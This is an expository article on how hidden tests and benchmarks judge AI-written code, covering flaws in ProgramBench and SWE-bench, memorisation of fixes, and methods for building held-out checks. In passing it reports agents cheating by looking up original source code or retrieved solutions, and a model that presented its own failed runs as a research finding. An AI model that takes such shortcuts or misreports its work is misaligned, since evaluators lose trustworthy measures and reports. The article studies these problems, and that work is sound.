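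In a repeat experiment on ten of the tasks, one program used the total price of each sale where the task required the price per item. This inflated monthly sales about fiftyfold, but the program passed all 16 of its tests. Another program used the wrong price column to calculate relative growth. Its test data were so simple that the right and wrong columns gave the same ratios.

For example, suppose every sale in the test data is for two items. The total price is then always twice the item price, so both grow at the same rate from year to year. A test of growth can distinguish them only if the quantities differ between years.

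Missing tests explain only part of the problem. After the third procedure, the researchers found 52 requirements that the programs violated. No test covered 24 of them, and the other 28 had tests that passed despite the violation.

### When the hidden reference is unfair

The score was zero out of 30, but for some tasks the reference was impossible to match. A program had to produce the same column names and number types as the original query, and the descriptions did not always give them. On one task, a column was named `total_sales` in the model's output and `sum(sales)` in the reference. No programmer could have guessed the reference's name, and many would prefer the model's.

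Liu and colleagues assigned each of the 30 failures from the third procedure to a main category. Eighteen were mismatches in column names or numeric precision that depended on the hidden reference, so by this count the reference was unfair in more than half of the failures. Another 11 concerned requirements that the model could have inferred from the description, and one program crashed.

But most of the programs would have failed a fairer comparison too. When the researchers ignored column names, converted numbers to a common type and sorted the rows, 27 of the 30 still did not match. Two of the other three had differed only in their column names. The third matched only because the query returned 94 rows when rerun, instead of the original 100. So at least 15 of the 18 programs with an unfair mismatch also had some other difference. Some of those differences may also have been impossible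 to foresee, such as how the reference marks missing values in subtotal rows.

A fairer test would therefore have given about two matches out of 30 instead of none. This hardly changes the conclusion about the model's own tests, which all 30 programs passed. The difference would matter much more when comparing two models that each got a few tasks right, because a guess about column names could decide which ranked first.

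The reference can also be wrong. For one query, the stored output had 53 rows, but the researchers got 2,513 when they reran it. They also could not reproduce the reference for another task. Leaving out both tasks did not change the result, since none of the programs matched on the remaining 28.

An evaluator can avoid much of this unfairness by stating the required names and types in the task description, or by ignoring names when comparing values. The evaluator can also let the programmer run the original program to discover its behavior.

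### The dispute over ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) takes this last approach with 200 existing programs, including small command-line tools, the SQLite database and the video converter FFmpeg. An agent receives a program and its documentation and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original as often as it likes but can't read its code. It has no internet access, because in earlier trials a panel of AI judges flagged three of four models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code.

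Another agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the hidden tests and could read the source code. It measured which lines of the original program its tests ran, then added more tests to reach the remaining lines. The researchers then discarded any test that the original program did not pass consistently and any that a dummy program could pass. This left about 249,000 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

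A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, none of the nine models had solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks.

These results led to an argument about whether the tasks were possible. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique published online, gives the example of seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. According to the critique, the hidden tests use two seqtk subcommands, including `kfreq`, that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention. An agent could run `kfreq` if it knew the name, but it would have little reason to try it.

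Yang and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that every tested behavior is discoverable because the agent can run the same command on the original program. They also report an audit of all 200 tasks that found no test of an undocumented flag or subcommand. If the critique is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case. Their first argument doesn't settle the matter either, because an agent can confirm a behavior this way only after it has thought of the command.

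A comment on the critique raised a different concern: many of the benchmark's published tests are labeled as ones that the original program itself fails. One task had 79 of these, about a tenth of its tests. The benchmark ignores tests with this label, as does a copy of it on Harbor, a platform for running evaluations, so they cannot lower anyone's score. They suggest that the test-writing agent was sometimes wrong about what the program does, which is the reason for running its tests on the original first.

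That filter doesn't remove tests of undocumented subcommands such as `kfreq`, however, because the original program passes them if they are correct. Checking tests against the original program shows that they are accurate, but an evaluator also has to check them against the documentation to see whether they are fair.

The dispute matters more when solving a task requires passing every test than when the score is the share of tests passed. One test that no agent could anticipate makes a task with 770 tests impossible to solve, but it lowers the pass rate by only 0.13 percentage points. Passing every test is hard even when all of them are fair. If a program has a 1% chance of failing each test and the failures are independent, it has about a 0.04% chance of passing all 770. With a 0.1% chance of failing each test, it still has only a 46% chance of passing them all.

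The average pass rates are therefore more informative about the models. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed about 52% and 51% of the tests on an average task, and GPT-5.4 passed 38%. A few undocumented subcommands can't explain scores that low. At least one task was also solvable, because GPT-5.5 solved it a week after the benchmark's release, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026).

The agents may also have explored too little. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task, including those for writing its own program, although it could have tested the original program's behavior hundreds of times. Across all nine models, 98% of runs ended because the agent chose to submit its work, not because it ran out of time or steps. Longer runs did only slightly better, though, so more exploration would probably not have been enough by itself.

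Yang and colleagues treat everything the original program does consistently as correct, including any bugs. The PHP checks instead required the documented behavior, even where the original no longer produced it. The better standard depends on who will use the new program. Someone with old scripts that rely on a bug needs a copy that reproduces it, while a new user would prefer one that follows the documentation. The same goes for undocumented features. It may be unfair to mark a model down for leaving out `kfreq`, but a scientist whose scripts call it still needs to know it is missing.

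## Repairs to real repositories judged by hidden tests

When the task is to copy an existing program, as in ProgramBench, a developer can run the original to see what the copy should do. A buggy program can't serve as the reference for its own repair, so evaluators usually judge the repair with the tests that the project's own developers wrote when they fixed the same bug.

### How a past repair becomes a task

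SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and discuss code. A user reports a bug there as an "issue". A developer proposes a change, or patch, in a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. According to *AIOS* (2024), a paper on software for running AI agents, the builders of SWE-bench reduced about 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks. The method has four steps:

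1. Keep the pull requests that resolve an issue and add or change tests.
2. Separate the developer's fix, known as the gold patch, from the tests.
3. Restore the project to its state just before the fix.
4. Run the tests with and without the gold patch, and keep the task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing.

The agent receives the issue text and the old version of the project, but not the tests that will grade its patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The others pass both before and after the gold patch, and check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if all of these tests pass.

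The hidden tests run the patch inside the project, so they can catch some incompatibilities that a test of an isolated function would miss. But the agent has no public test score, so the gap between public and hidden scores can't be calculated. The hidden score is itself a proxy for the quality of the repair, and its usefulness depends on how often it agrees with a careful judgment of that repair. The tests are also hidden only while the agent works. They are in the project's public history with the fix, and a model may have seen both in training.

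### Tests that are too weak or too strict

The function `nthroot_mod` in SymPy, a mathematics library, finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. One task is to fix a bug in which the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The task description includes the example n = 5, a = 17² and p = 17.

If the hidden tests contained only that example, a patch that returns only 0 whenever a is a multiple of p would pass. The patch is correct for every prime p, but the tests would be too weak to show that it can miss solutions when p isn't prime. For example, if n = 2, a = 4 and p = 4, both 0 and 2 are solutions, and the patch would miss the 2.

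The real tests, by contrast, check more than the task describes. The original pull request fixed three issues and added support for non-prime p, but the task describes only the missing zero. Models often made the described repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A test with p = 4 is therefore necessary if the description asks for support for non-prime p, and unfair if it doesn't.

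Tests can also be too strict about how a developer writes the code. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the issue asks for type hints to appear in the diagrams that one of its tools draws. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the hidden test file imports it. If an agent solves the problem with a function of any other name, Python can't load the test file, and the patch fails before the tests check any diagrams.

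Weak tests raise scores and strict tests lower them, so a benchmark with both can have a plausible average even when its results for many individual repairs are wrong.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks. It had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and in 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it reported that many faults remained, stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

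| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 (public set) |
| Chosen for close review | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 by the first review, 249 by the second |
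| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of all tasks | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The much-quoted 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that were hard for o3, not among the whole benchmark. Of those 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for behavior missing from the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

Choosing tasks that a model fails is a good way to find over-strict tests but a poor way to find weak ones, since models tend to pass tasks with weak tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that in its own data, tasks that no attempt solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions.

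In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the number of flawed tasks could be higher than either count.

In one of the flawed tasks, the agent must print entries from a table of contents. The description shows one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the description fails.

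Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent such mismatches in *SWE-Bench Pro* by adding a list of requirements to each task and, where the tests call new functions, the names of those functions. When they removed this information, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives, but some of it probably occurred because the requirements also tell the agent what to build. They acknowledge as a limitation that the benchmark relies on tests, which a correct solution may fail.

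OpenAI has a conflict of interest in judging this benchmark. Its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on it, far behind the 80.3% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. But the 731 tasks are public, so anyone can check the faults OpenAI describes.

### Remembered repairs

For its first audit, OpenAI also tested whether models had memorised the tasks. GPT-5 received each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit memorised details from another model. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix to Django, a web framework, including the line numbers. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorised, so these results show that the models had been exposed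 to some tasks but not how much this affected their scores.

Memory matters most when the tests are too strict. The tests for another Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

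Later scores suggest that this happens often. If the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led a public leaderboard with 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026). It failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Some of those tasks may have been fairer than the auditors thought, and a good programmer can sometimes guess a name from the surrounding code. But the model seems more likely to have remembered a parameter name like `edit_only` than to have guessed it.

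An agent with internet access can also look up the answer. In 4.3% of the training runs that the Qwen team reviewed, the agent retrieved material containing the solution. Those runs succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. The team then trained a model with a filter for faulty tasks and a monitor for shortcuts. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of solving tasks through shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the rate of solving them legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both rates are shares of all tasks, the total score fell from 69% to 61% even though the model solved many more tasks legitimately.

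### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

On the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the top pass rate rose by 57 points in eight months, partly because researchers changed how they ran the models. GPT-5 set the starting score of 23.3% at medium effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. Deng and colleagues also report results without the $2 limit, where GPT-5 at high effort rose from 25.9% to 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 17.6% to 42.7%. The models and tasks were the same, so new abilities can't explain these gains of 16 and 25 points. If GPT-5 at medium effort would have gained about as much, removing the $2 limit accounts for 28% to 44% of the 57-point rise.

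The tests stayed the same, so their flaws alone can't explain the rise in scores. The flaws could still distort the rise if the newer model was better at passing flawed tasks for the wrong reasons. A worst-case calculation shows how large this effect could be. The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, which leaves 482. Claude Fable 5 passed about 587 tasks in total. Even if those included all 249 broken ones, it passed about 338 of the other 482, or 70%. The run that scored 23.3% passed 170 tasks, which is at most 35% of the 482. The pass rate on the sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled.

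The same calculation is less reassuring when it starts from Claude Sonnet 4.5's score without the cost limit, which is a fairer baseline. That score was 43.6%, so Sonnet 4.5 could have solved as many as 66% of the sound tasks, only four percentage points below Fable 5's minimum. The gap would be that small only if Sonnet 4.5 failed every broken task and Fable 5 passed them all, which is very unlikely.

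Exposure is harder to establish. OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder signs of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But Claude Fable 5 came out later, when the tasks had been public for longer. It must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that OpenAI counted as having unfair instructions or tests, excluding those whose main fault was weak tests. Those tasks account for four or five points of its score, though good guesses may explain some of the passes.

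So about 16 to 25 of the 57 points probably come from a bigger budget. Ability probably accounts for most of the other 32 to 41, since at least 70% of the sound tasks would be a lot to memorise. Separating these effects more reliably would require scores for the old and new models on tasks that neither could have seen.

### Private tasks with the same kind of tests

Besides its public set, which comes from 11 projects, SWE-Bench Pro has 858 hidden tasks from 12 other open-source projects and 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Deng and colleagues are saving the 858 tasks, which they call the "held-out set", for future checks on overfitting, and report no scores for them. They do report results on the startups' code, which they call the commercial set. The table gives pass rates in percent.

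| Model | Public, $2 limit | Public, no $2 limit | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | – | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9 | 41.8 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3 | – | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5 | – | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 42.7 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | – | 3.6 |

The best commercial score, 17.8%, can't fairly be compared with Claude Fable 5's 80.3% on the public set, because the models are most of a year apart. Deng and colleagues' own comparison, between 17.8% and the mid-40s, may also be unfair, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the commercial runs had the $2 limit. If they did, the difference for each model is only 1 to 10 points, which could come from memorised public tasks or from the startups' code being harder to understand.

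For the two open-source sets, Deng and colleagues chose projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them. Private code is a stronger safeguard, since a model can't remember a fix that was never online. But keeping code private doesn't improve the tests. The private tasks were made by the same procedure as the public ones, and their tests also began as a developer's check on one particular change. If that procedure produced flaws in 30% of the public tasks, many of the private tasks are probably flawed too, and outsiders can't audit them.

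Strict tests can distort scores more on private tasks than on public ones. Suppose the tests for 30% of tasks require a name that nobody could infer, and a model solves 80% of the rest. It scores 56% on private tasks. On public tasks it scores 71%, because it has memorized half of the unguessable names. Memorization doesn't inflate the private score, but that score understates the model's ability by 24 points.

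Other benchmarks use new tasks instead of secret ones. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes two. SWE-rebench keeps collecting recent tasks from GitHub, and DeepSWE has 113 original tasks in 91 projects, with newly written solutions that the projects never merged. Writing a task from scratch also lets its author match the tests to the description. OpenAI now favors benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

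### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

The most direct check on hidden tests is to have people review the same patches. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, did this on a small scale in August 2025. Its *Research Update* covers 18 tasks from two large projects. Each task had taken the original developers 20 minutes to four hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

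Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. One of these got the core function wrong. The other three worked, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three of the four lacked proper documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

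A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 of the original human patches, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier.

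METR divided each model's merge rate by that 68% to allow for the reviewers' strictness, so a model with 34% of its patches judged mergeable gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' test scores were still 24 points higher than their merge scores after this adjustment, compared with 35 points before it. The unadjusted figures imply that the maintainers would have merged somewhat under 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests.

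Maintainers rejected patches for different reasons, and only some of those reasons reveal gaps in the tests. When a maintainer rejects a patch because it doesn't fix the bug or because it breaks other code, the patch contains an error that the tests didn't detect. Objections to verbose code concern a standard that the tests weren't designed to measure. Both kinds of rejection occurred with every generation of model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

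The maintainers in METR's study also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue, though with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI found flaws in a much larger share of the tasks it audited, 59.4%, but it had picked tasks that a strong model often failed. A patch that fails a flawed test can also still be wrong.

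The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the results as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents.

### A tie on benchmarks and 17 points at work

Human grading can also separate models that look alike on benchmarks. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on tasks from Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

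Little of this concerns programming alone. Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* 11 tasks from an earlier round that Epoch published in October, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models in that round did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The 17 points are therefore weak evidence about which model writes better patches.

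An overall index can be misleading about programming ability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### Screening the tests before any agent runs

Auditors usually find over-strict tests after a benchmark has been in use for months. Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to remove them before releasing their benchmark, *SWE-sweep*, on 30 November. Such tests are a particular problem in SWE-sweep because an agent receives a whole project and has to find and fix as many bugs as it can without any bug reports. This gives it even less chance of guessing a name that a test requires.

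The researchers started with 704,386 candidate bugs from 100 projects. For 9,057 of them, they could confirm that the hidden tests failed on the chosen version of the code and passed with the developer's fix. Further checks reduced these to 4,068. To survive, a bug had to meet several conditions:

- The project itself shows that the behavior is wrong, for instance in its documentation, types or existing tests.
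- The hidden tests are not overly specific.
- The fix doesn't contradict another fix in the benchmark or any existing test.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made many of these judgments, and a bug stayed in only if all three agreed. On the first condition, each model judged every bug three times, and 40% of the candidates failed. Four people then checked 50 of the surviving bugs. For 49, three of the four agreed that an agent could discover the bug from the project alone. They did not check whether the tests were too specific, so the evidence on that point is less direct.

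GPT-5.6 Sol did best, fixing 4.7% of the bugs. When Lieret and colleagues gave it the original issue reports for 684 of them, it fixed 75.3% of those, so finding the bugs was much harder than repairing them. This also means that at most a quarter of the 684 bugs can have tests that are impossible to pass with only the reports to go on. Remembering the fixes might have helped the model, because they are public.

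Lieret and colleagues accept that their filters, including the requirement that three models agree, may exclude meaningful bugs. Two of the three judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also among the models tested, so this requirement may favour bugs that those models recognise easily. An agent also gets no credit for repairing a real bug that is missing from the list.

Weak tests also remain a problem. On average, a repair must turn only 1.6 tests from failing to passing, so a patch could handle the developer's example but miss similar cases. Purpose-built tests like those for contest problems would catch more of these patches. The gold patch could serve as the reference implementation, but only for behavior the project clearly specifies. Otherwise the new tests would enforce one developer's choices, as the import of `get_annotation` did.

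## How to build a held-out check

SWE-sweep's filters had to work for thousands of bugs, but a company that wants to install a single generated function can build a check specific to what that function has to do. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A company's billing program has an old routine, `daily_totals`, which takes a list of charges and a time zone and returns the total for each local day. Each charge has an ID, an amount in dollars, and a time in UTC. A coding agent has written a replacement that passes all 40 public tests. Those tests use lists of at most 20 charges, all from Phoenix, which doesn't observe daylight saving time.

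### What the public tests leave out

The evaluator starts by listing the ways that real inputs can differ from the tested ones.

| | Public tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Size | up to 20 charges | up to 2 million |
| Time zone | Phoenix | 30 zones, most with clock changes |
| Duplicates | none | the payment service sometimes sends a charge twice, with the same ID |

Clock changes are worth testing because they alter the length of a day. In New York, 1 November 2026 lasts 25 hours. A function that assumes 24 hours will end the day at 11 p.m. and move a charge made at 11:30 p.m. to 2 November.

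The evaluator then reads every piece of code that calls the old routine and lists what it relies on:

- Totals are whole numbers of cents. On most computers, 19.99 × 100 comes out slightly below 1,999, so a function that drops the fraction loses a cent.
- Days are in date order, because the invoice program treats the last one as the latest.
- An empty list causes an `EmptyInput` error, which a nightly job catches and records as a day without sales.

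Any requirement on either list that is missing from the task description should go into it. Otherwise the hidden tests may be unfair.

### Recorded inputs and hidden settings

The evaluator next collects the files that the old routine processed over the past year, removes customers' names and draws 200 files at random. The failure rate on these files estimates how often users would see a failure. But if only one file in 180 includes a clock change, there is about a one-in-three chance that the sample has none. A function that failed on every clock change but handled everything else correctly would still pass 99.4% of randomly drawn files. The evaluator therefore also picks 30 files with clock changes and reports their results separately.

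As in the GPU-kernel study, the description should leave out the specific settings used in the check, and these should be hard to list in advance. It can include the fact that clocks change, but not which zones, dates or file sizes are tested. An author who expects a test of clock changes will probably think of New York, but may not think of Lord Howe Island in Australia, where the clocks move by half an hour.

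### Tests that don't need the right answer

A property-based test checks a statement that should be true for every valid input, so nobody has to work out each answer by hand. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the idea as

for every input x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)),

where f is the program, pre(x) means that x is valid, and P is the property. The test has four steps:

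1. A generator draws a random valid input.
2. The program runs on it.
3. An oracle, the code that decides whether a result is acceptable, checks the property.
4. If the check fails, the testing tool looks for a smaller input that also fails, which makes the fault easier to find.

For the billing function, the test could look like this:

```
for charges, zone in random_cases(1000):
    result = daily_totals(charges, zone)
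    days = [day for day, cents in result]
    assert days == sorted(set(days))
    assert all(type(cents) is int for day, cents in result)
    assert sum(cents for day, cents in result) == distinct_cents(charges)
```

The three assertions check that each day appears once and in order, that each total is a whole number, and that the totals add up to the sum of all charges, counting each ID once.

The generator needs as much care as the property. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, tested a function that inserts an item into an ordered list, and 81 of 100 random lists had at most one item because short lists are more likely to be in order by chance. A billing generator that drew 20 IDs at random from a million would have a similar problem, since there would be only about a 2% chance that any of 100 lists would contain a duplicate.

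A property can also be too weak. Naziri and colleagues note that a sorting function can lose items and still pass a test that checks only whether its output is in order. Similarly, a billing function that moves a charge to the wrong day passes all three assertions above.

Language models can write useful property-based tests, even for complex software. Naziri and colleagues used an agent to test ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler, and sent 180 bug reports to the developers. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, developers had confirmed 65, rejected three, and not yet answered the rest. But false alarms are common. In an earlier evaluation of the same agent on Python packages, its creators reviewed 50 of its higher-ranked reports and judged 28 to be real bugs. An evaluator should confirm that a failure is a real bug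 before rejecting a function because of it.

A metamorphic test runs the program twice, on inputs that differ in a known way, and checks how the outputs are related. For the billing function, the evaluator can take a recorded file, add a second copy of one charge and shuffle the list. The totals should stay the same. This catches a function that counts duplicates twice, and it works even when nobody knows the file's correct totals. It won't catch the 24-hour mistake, because the function makes the same mistake both times.

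### Comparing the new function with the old one

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same input and compares their outputs. Here, the evaluator runs the old and new functions on all the recorded files and compares each day's total. This can catch the 24-hour mistake if the old function handles clock changes correctly.

The totals should match to the cent. If a program's correct output varies between runs, the check would need a tolerance. The evaluator could set it by running the original twice, as in FastKernels.

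A difference shows that at least one function is wrong or that the description allows both answers, so a person has to decide which. If the old routine assumed 24-hour days, the test would report every correct replacement as faulty and miss any replacement that made the same mistake, so the evaluator should work out the answers to a few clock-change cases by hand.

### Searching for difficult inputs

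Random tests can easily miss the worst case, but an evaluator can search for it. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, a system from June 2026, use such a search while a language model writes heuristics, which are quick rules for problems that are too large to solve exactly. One of their tasks is online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the program must fit them into as few bins as it can. The system works as follows:

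1. The language model proposes heuristics, and the system scores them on five example inputs.
2. Every five rounds, a separate search looks for an input on which the current best heuristic does badly. It describes each candidate input by 18 numbers that control the mix of item sizes, then combines and randomly changes the candidates over four rounds.
3. If a candidate is further than a distance ε from the nearest original example, the search moves it back to that distance. This keeps the inputs fairly realistic.
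4. The system adds the hardest input to the examples and rescores all the heuristics.

The held-out check ran the finished heuristics on five kinds of size distribution that differed from the original examples. It measured waste, the number of extra bins as a percentage of the theoretical minimum. With 5,000 items, average waste was 4.78% for EoH, an earlier system that scores heuristics only on fixed examples, and 1.67% for RAISE. Best Fit, a textbook rule, wasted 1.95%, less than half as much as the EoH heuristic tuned on fixed examples.

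According to the abstract, existing methods "degrade by up to 19×" under distribution shift. That figure appears to come from dividing EoH's 5.30% waste on one distribution by RAISE's 0.27%. This ratio compares two methods on the same inputs, so it does not measure how much either got worse after the shift.

RAISE's lead over Best Fit may also be partly a selection effect. The researchers tried four values of ε on these test inputs, and the 1.67% is the best result. The other three values gave 1.93% to 2.86%. On two other tasks, scheduling and delivery routes, they used one value of ε throughout, and RAISE beat the next-best method in four of five comparisons, but by less than 1%.

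In RAISE, the difficult inputs help shape the program, so they are part of the public evaluation set. For a held-out check, the evaluator would run only the search for difficult inputs, after the author has finished the program. In the billing example, the search varies the number of charges, the share of duplicates and the spread of times to find the file that takes the program longest to process. It stays below 3 million charges and avoids patterns that the payment service could never produce.

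Suppose the new function turns out to be slow when many charges have the same timestamp. To find duplicates, it compares each charge with all the others from the same millisecond. This is fast for ordinary files, but card terminals that have been offline upload their charges together, all with the same timestamp. An upload of 300,000 charges would need about 45 billion comparisons.

### Combined tests and a rule for passing

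Testing one condition at a time can miss faults that appear only when conditions combine, as with SpecBench's SQL database. The billing function has three clock conditions (no change, forward or back), three duplicate conditions (none, next to each other or far apart) and two file sizes. That makes 18 combinations, few enough to test all of them.

The evaluator should also test the function inside the whole program by running a copy of the billing program on a month of records, once with each version of the function, and comparing every invoice. Suppose the totals match but the charges on some invoices are in a different order, because the new function sorted the list it was given and the invoice program later prints that list. The description of what callers rely on didn't say that the function must leave the list unchanged. The evaluator adds that requirement and writes a test that compares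 the list before and after the call.

The evaluator sets the rule for passing before seeing any results:

- The function must pass every correctness test, including all those with clock changes.
- It must process any permitted file within 20 seconds.
- On ordinary recorded files, its median time may be at most 10% longer than the old routine's, with the two versions taking turns on the same machine.

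The 20-second limit comes from the nightly job, which has a minute to finish. Without the limit, the function could pass because it is usually fast enough and still delay the job after a large upload.

### Tests written by a language model

A language model could write many of these tests, but someone has to check them. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (March 2026), Haroon, Khan and Gulzar had eight models write tests for short Java and Python programs. They then made small changes to the programs and asked for new tests in a fresh session. Some changes altered the program's behavior, such as making a loop stop one step early, while others, such as renaming a variable, did not. The study covered 22,374 program variants.

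| | Original program | Behavior changed | Behavior unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed | 100% | 66.5% | 78.9% |
| Branches covered | 76.1% | 60.6% | 69.2% |

(Branches are the different paths a program can take at each decision.)

After the code's behavior was changed, 23,977 tests failed, and 99% of these passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models were writing tests for programs memorized in training instead of the code they were given.

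Many of these failures may have another explanation. The models received no description of what the programs were for, and a loop that stops one step early looks like a bug. A developer may want a test that fails on such a program. Selection also accounts for part of the fall from 100%, because the researchers kept only programs that passed every test in the first set. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to try 2,155 Python programs to find 100 of these. A second set of tests for the same unchanged programs would probably have had some failures.

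The results still suggest a risk when requirements are unusual. A model that sees only the billing code might expect an ordinary sum and write a test that counts duplicate charges twice. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which tests treat a bug in the code as the intended behavior. The evaluator can reduce both risks by giving the model the description and the list of what callers rely on, but not the new function's code.

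AI-written tests can be very effective when the model has good context. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), such tests detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. The human tests were general-purpose, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person would do with the same context.

### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults:

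1. Start with a correct program.
2. Make many copies, each with one small fault. These are the mutants.
3. Run the tests on every mutant. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant.
4. Divide the number killed by the total to get the mutation score, then examine the survivors.

*Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of an absolute-value function that returns x if x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. A mutant changes the condition to x = 0. A test that only uses the input 0 still passes, but a test with the input 5 fails because the mutant returns −5. Mutation testing assumes that real faults are small deviations from correct code, and that tests that catch simple faults will also catch complex ones.

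The mutation score can show whether a kind of test is worth adding. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), property-based tests for four modules killed only three of 366 mutants that the hand-written tests had missed. Code coverage is less informative because higher coverage does not always mean finding more bugs, as *Etna* (2026) notes.

A check can also be too strict, and testing it on faulty mutants won't reveal that. *QuCheck* (2025) measured false alarms by running its tests on altered programs that were still correct. Running the billing evaluator on several correct solutions and several wrong ones can show whether it is too strict or too lenient. The correct solutions should come from different authors, because near-copies from one model may all happen to pass the same unfair test.

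| Program | Should it pass? | Result on the first draft of the tests | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds charges to a running total for each day | Yes | Passed | None |
| Sorts a copy of the list, then adds | Yes | Failed on the wording of the error | Check only the type of error |
| Assumes 24-hour days | No | Failed | None |
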